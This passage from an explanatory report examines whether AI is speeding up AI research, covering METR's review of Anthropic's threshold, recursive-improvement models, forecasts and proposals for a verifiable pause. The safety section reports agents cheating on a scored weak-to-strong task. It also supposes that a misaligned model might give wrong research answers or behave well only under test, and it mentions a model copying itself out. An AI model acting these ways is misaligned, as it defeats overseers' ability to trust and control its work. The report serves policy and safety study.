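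In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

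METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, so nobody could be sure whether the models had crossed the threshold, although the public report sounded certain.

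METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, in its review of the previous risk report. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it. The threshold is supposed to detect this situation.

By early November, Anthropic's position had moved closer to METR's. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She reads METR's report as satisfying both conditions, since it finds that progress has doubled and that AI is probably the main reason progress is still so fast.

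Her conclusion follows if METR's central estimate is right, but an acceleration of 1.3, which wouldn't have surprised METR, would be well short of the threshold. The baselines may also differ, because METR compared the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had been faster at some earlier time, the threshold is harder to reach than METR's estimate implies. But Anthropic's staff were already using Claude for much of their work by mid-2025, so METR's baseline probably includes some help from AI, and a comparison with a period before that help could show a larger increase.

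### Did other developers speed up too?

The pattern in Epoch AI's public index is hard to reconcile with coding agents being the main cause. In response to METR's assessment, the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The best scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's models produced that acceleration. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

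Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. If agents explain Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, since its researchers also use them heavily. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

Epoch AI has found separate evidence that reasoning models can speed up AI progress. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, then compared how well each curve predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers can evidently speed up progress by changing how they train models, without much help from agents.

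This explanation and METR's both allow for a large cause other than AI in late 2025, and they disagree mainly about what has kept Anthropic's pace high since then. METR had data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for it, so it could have examined nostalgebraist's explanation directly. Readers can't tell whether researcher L had this factor in mind.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A developer can increase reinforcement learning's share of its compute only until it takes up most of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, found that the length of tasks AI could handle was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending. If Anthropic's pace stays high after its spending on reinforcement learning has levelled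 off, AI assistance becomes a better explanation. This test would take a while, because OpenAI's faster pace has lasted well beyond 2024.

An industry-wide trend can also get steeper without any company speeding up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total grew faster mainly because Anthropic made up more of it. Similarly, the best score on a capabilities index can start rising faster when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

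OpenAI's November figures are another reason not to apply METR's result to every lab. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, and that code per contributor had also grown steeply. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, we should see a large effect at OpenAI as well.

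That is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments may have stopped rising because OpenAI's processors were busy. Researchers could still be choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. Most of the increase in agent use may also be too recent to have affected a finished model.

### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI makes research faster, we might also see more discoveries in fields where people publish their results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed all the data. METR audited the results as well as it could but warned that mistakes probably remained.

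The clearest change was in computer security. These are the numbers of vulnerabilities that developers disclosed in their software:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) |

For cURL, a tool for transferring data, 15 of the 36 reports showed some sign that AI was involved, and 12 of those 15 were of low severity. Across all software, one database recorded a 10% rise in vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while vulnerabilities in general rose by 45%. This gap suggests that many of the extra discoveries matter less than the total implies, though it may change because attackers can take months or years to use a flaw.

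Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, but that the change is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, and they consider this weak evidence of acceleration.

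The note found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the closest of the three fields to AI R&D. It followed seven long-running efforts, including the nanoGPT speedrun and Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points (the standard measure of chess strength) a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. Contributors credited a language model in only one change to its main code, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI had made five credited contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, but they were a small part of the total improvement.

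Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle, since AI systems have done well at optimising individual programs. People may have spent far more money on finding security flaws than on improving chess programs. Some of these algorithms may also be close to their limits, or hard for language models to improve. Another possible explanation is that security researchers publish the flaws they find so that people can fix them, whereas a lab that discovers a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Progress could therefore have sped up inside the labs without any change in the public record.

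## Could the speed-up feed on itself?

Better AI tools help researchers build the next model sooner, and that model is in turn a better tool. Whether progress would keep getting faster depends on how quickly researchers run out of good ideas. Some published estimates imply that it would, and others that it would not. A rough calculation from the summer of 2026 suggests that this feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

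### One AI researcher becomes two

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which one AI system does all of a lab's research on fixed hardware and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab's software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and the doubling after that takes four and a half.

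Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress still speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Economists have a more general version. Let *A* be the quality of the lab's software, measured by how much research a fixed set of processors can do with it. If AI systems do all the research, *A* grows at the rate

g = k × A^(λ − β)

where *k* sets the initial pace. The return to research effort is λ: if the lab doubles its effort, improvements come 2^λ times as fast. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The other parameter, β, is how quickly ideas get harder. Once quality has doubled, the same effort brings percentage gains that are smaller by a factor of 2^β.

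Take λ = 0.6, and suppose that the first doubling takes six months. The outcome depends heavily on β:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | +7% | −19% |
| Time until *A* is about 1,000 times as high | 3.7 years | 15 years |
| Time the next doubling takes | 3 months | 4 years |

The ratio *r* = λ/β is 1.2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The ratio alone doesn't determine how fast this happens. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, *r* is also 1.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 0.7%.

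In the first case, the formula gives infinite quality after seven and a half years, so it must stop applying before then. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

Researchers estimate *r* from the past, when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought collected these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

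| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough because it is based on growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, as a stand-in for research effort. Even the image recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson allowed for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made that progress while their computing power was growing.

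Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for Epoch AI but distrust them. They first measured research effort by counting the papers in each field, but fields borrow from one another. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers would leave out that work. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

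Their second attempt used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from late 2022 onwards. Measured in natural logarithms, training efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, which implies

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly on the line, but OpenAI's compute was growing, while the loop runs on fixed hardware. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and stays fixed, extra AI labour has only a third of the effect. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1. The same correction would reduce λ in the earlier example from 0.6 to 0.2. With β at 0.5, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 19% instead of raising it by 7%.

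A lab may be able to avoid part of this penalty. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. How much this helps depends on whether researchers can keep learning about large models from small ones, which nobody has settled.

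The formula also doesn't account for experiments that have to wait for the results of others, so it implies that a lab adding a million researchers would benefit at once. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Most such models also treat better AI as more copies of the same AI, but infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be of little use. It isn't clear whether correcting for this would raise or lower *r*.

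Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to turn these uncertainties into probabilities by choosing a range for each unknown and running many simulations. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation at 60%. They also gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess. The simulations help show which guesses affect the results most, but they can't make the guesses more accurate.

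### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of what happens after full automation and ask how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their test has three steps:

- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
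- Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- Those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort in turn, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

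To estimate the gain so far, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift at that time and, with Opus 4.8, the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. This works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. An uplift of 1.5 to 3, which fits the other evidence better, would mean only 3–7% per point.

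The threshold is very uncertain. Published estimates of efficiency growth include sixfold and tenfold a year. If research effort tripled each year, a gain of about 9% per point would be enough at the first rate, and about 7% at the second. But labs now give far more compute to coding agents, so research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The gain per point has probably been rising too, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent jump.

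When METR introduced the paper in July, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that no possible bottleneck had overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's compute and staff have both kept growing and we can't observe what its pace would be without that growth.

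### A stall, compounding gains or a closed loop

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. Models might never acquire a great researcher's judgement, or the supply of chips and electricity might not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues add political resistance as a possible cause, noting that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. But it largely can't measure research judgement, so this trend is weaker evidence that models will acquire it.

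In the second future, AI systems do most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic considers this the most likely outcome, and it resembles what the leading labs already do. The gains can compound even if *r* is below 1, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more processors and data. This economic loop is slower than one that needs only software, because it depends on building chip factories and power stations.

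In the third, AI systems design their successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how quickly they find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and verify the work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrower version is more plausible in the near term, in which AI speeds up its own progress at tasks with clear scores, such as programming and mathematics, but improves less at messier work. A lab's systems could then be very good at speeding up training code but still mediocre at deciding what to train.

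Sceptics doubt that any of this would look like an explosion from outside. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it now rarely gets right, but expects the constraints on software development to stay largely the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Kapoor helped lead the study in which agents' papers on two open questions received clear rejections.

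The slow-adoption argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI labs, which can use a new model the day they finish training it. Anthropic partly agrees with the sceptics, noting that more intelligence isn't enough to learn what a drug does over decades of use, so daily life might change slowly for most people even if AI research were limited only by processor speed.

### Dates for automated research

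In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Josephson (2025) points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that such a fast takeoff may depend on a software intelligence explosion.

The scenario predicted that in early 2026 AI would be making the leading lab's algorithmic progress 50% faster. That was a good prediction. Redwood Research and Kwa estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic at 1.55 and 2.5 respectively, which under Greenblatt's formula would make algorithmic progress 27% and 65% faster. But the scenario's boldest predictions are for 2027, and Anthropic reported in August that Claude did none of the company's AI R&D fully autonomously.

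The companies expect automation soon, but somewhat later than the scenario does. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark and OpenAI's leaders see evidence that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to make their technology sound powerful. Even if Clark is right, the successor might be only slightly better and take just as long to build, so progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate.

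Outside forecasts are more cautious, though most are older. In METR's pilot study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (processors combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave a median of 8%. In February 2026, Kwa's simplified model, which METR summarises in *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI R&D in about 2032.

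By Anthropic's own figures, the share of AI R&D that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every half-year, it would reach 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% in early 2027. Two points aren't enough to show which curve is right, and even at 100% people would still be supervising the work. The fully autonomous share is still zero, so it has no trend to extend.

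Other figures have kept rising. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's directors updated the British government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI's researchers now direct an average of almost six agent-workdays for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating.

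ai-monitor also reports that agents complete almost half of OpenAI's several-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI had already found a similar share among successful tasks in the six months before September, so the agents may be doing much more work while still needing help almost as often.

Hyperdimensional predicted that the labs' effective workforces would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, then to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's internal platform now runs about 30,000 agents at once. If each agent counts as a worker, the first part of the prediction has come true, although many agents may be waiting for a test to finish or repeating one another's mistakes.

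### Does safety research speed up equally?

People in AI safety have long hoped that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, which could then help align more capable systems. People would have to check the first automated researcher thoroughly, but wouldn't have to solve every later problem themselves. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, faster progress need not mean less safety work on each model.

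Some of this work should speed up just as much. Agents can write monitoring software, search for security flaws and build thousands of test situations. Anthropic's agents also did well on the weak-to-strong problem, but that problem had a score, and the agents found ways to cheat on it.

Most of the disagreement is about checking the research. A lab can tell within days whether a new kernel is faster, but it is much harder to tell whether a training method has made a model honest or only taught it to behave well when it notices a test. If the AI system that did the research is itself misaligned, it may also have a reason to give a wrong answer. People then have to check the work slowly while everything else speeds up.

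Suppose a safety team normally completes ten studies between one model and the next. If AI makes development of the next model twice as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the team completes seven and a half. To get back to ten, the company could give the team a third more resources. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July. A third more would bring that to 8%, which a rich company can afford. But extra processors won't help much if the team is short of people who can judge the results.

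The AI Security Institute warns that faster development could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess their risks and test safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods, and nobody has reliably shown that these methods would still hold for more powerful systems.

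Anthropic says it is unsure how alignment would turn out in a closed loop. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop development if they found none, but their faults might also compound. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to tell which of these was happening.

### Disclosure

Outsiders can't tell from released models alone whether the loop is getting stronger, so many proposals begin by asking labs to disclose more. Cunningham and colleagues most want labs to publish three things: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and how much the models contribute to research, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Economists could use these figures to replace most of the guesses behind the 15% threshold.

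The AI Security Institute's primer also covers what evidence would help governments and the public keep track, and the letter to Burnham shows some of what is already available. It combines OpenAI's agent-workdays, the AI-led share of Anthropic's R&D and METR's estimate of the pace of progress. These complement one another because they measure use, delegation and results respectively. For example, if agent use rose tenfold and the pace of progress didn't change, that would be good evidence of a bottleneck. Toner and colleagues likewise looked for evidence that could settle disagreements between experts. Many of these disagreements come from different assumptions about how AI research works.

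Forethought proposed in 2025 that companies measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. Companies would also commit not to build systems that push progress past a set pace, perhaps five times the recent one, without first taking precautions. These could include security strong enough to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, and outside approval for the riskiest decisions. The dispute over whether Anthropic has already reached its own twofold threshold suggests that companies would have to start preparing well before their best estimate of the pace reached the limit.

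### A slowdown that others can verify

During the UN General Assembly in September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with two other organisations, urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response by the Future of Life Institute's policy director to a joint statement by heads of state, called for immediate limits on its use. Such limits need a precise definition of recursive self-improvement. Limiting only full automation would change nothing today, because no lab is doing it yet, while limiting any use of AI to improve AI would cover an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training script.

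Burnham wants a G20 agreement in 2027. He considers international agreement urgent, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways independent auditors can check.

Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and it plans to help develop ways to verify one. A coordinated pause would require several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic expects that this would mainly change which company leads.

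Verifying an agreement to pause is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use the same kinds of processors as ordinary computing. A lab that secretly carried on while the others paused could also gain a large lead. Anthropic cites the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but says these arrangements took decades to build.

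Counting the compute in each training run wouldn't be enough to detect a software loop, which would improve models without larger runs. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that applied only above that level would have missed them. Inspectors would also need to know how many processors a lab gives to experiments and research agents. They could count the machines in a data centre, but they would need the company's own records to find out what the agents were working on.
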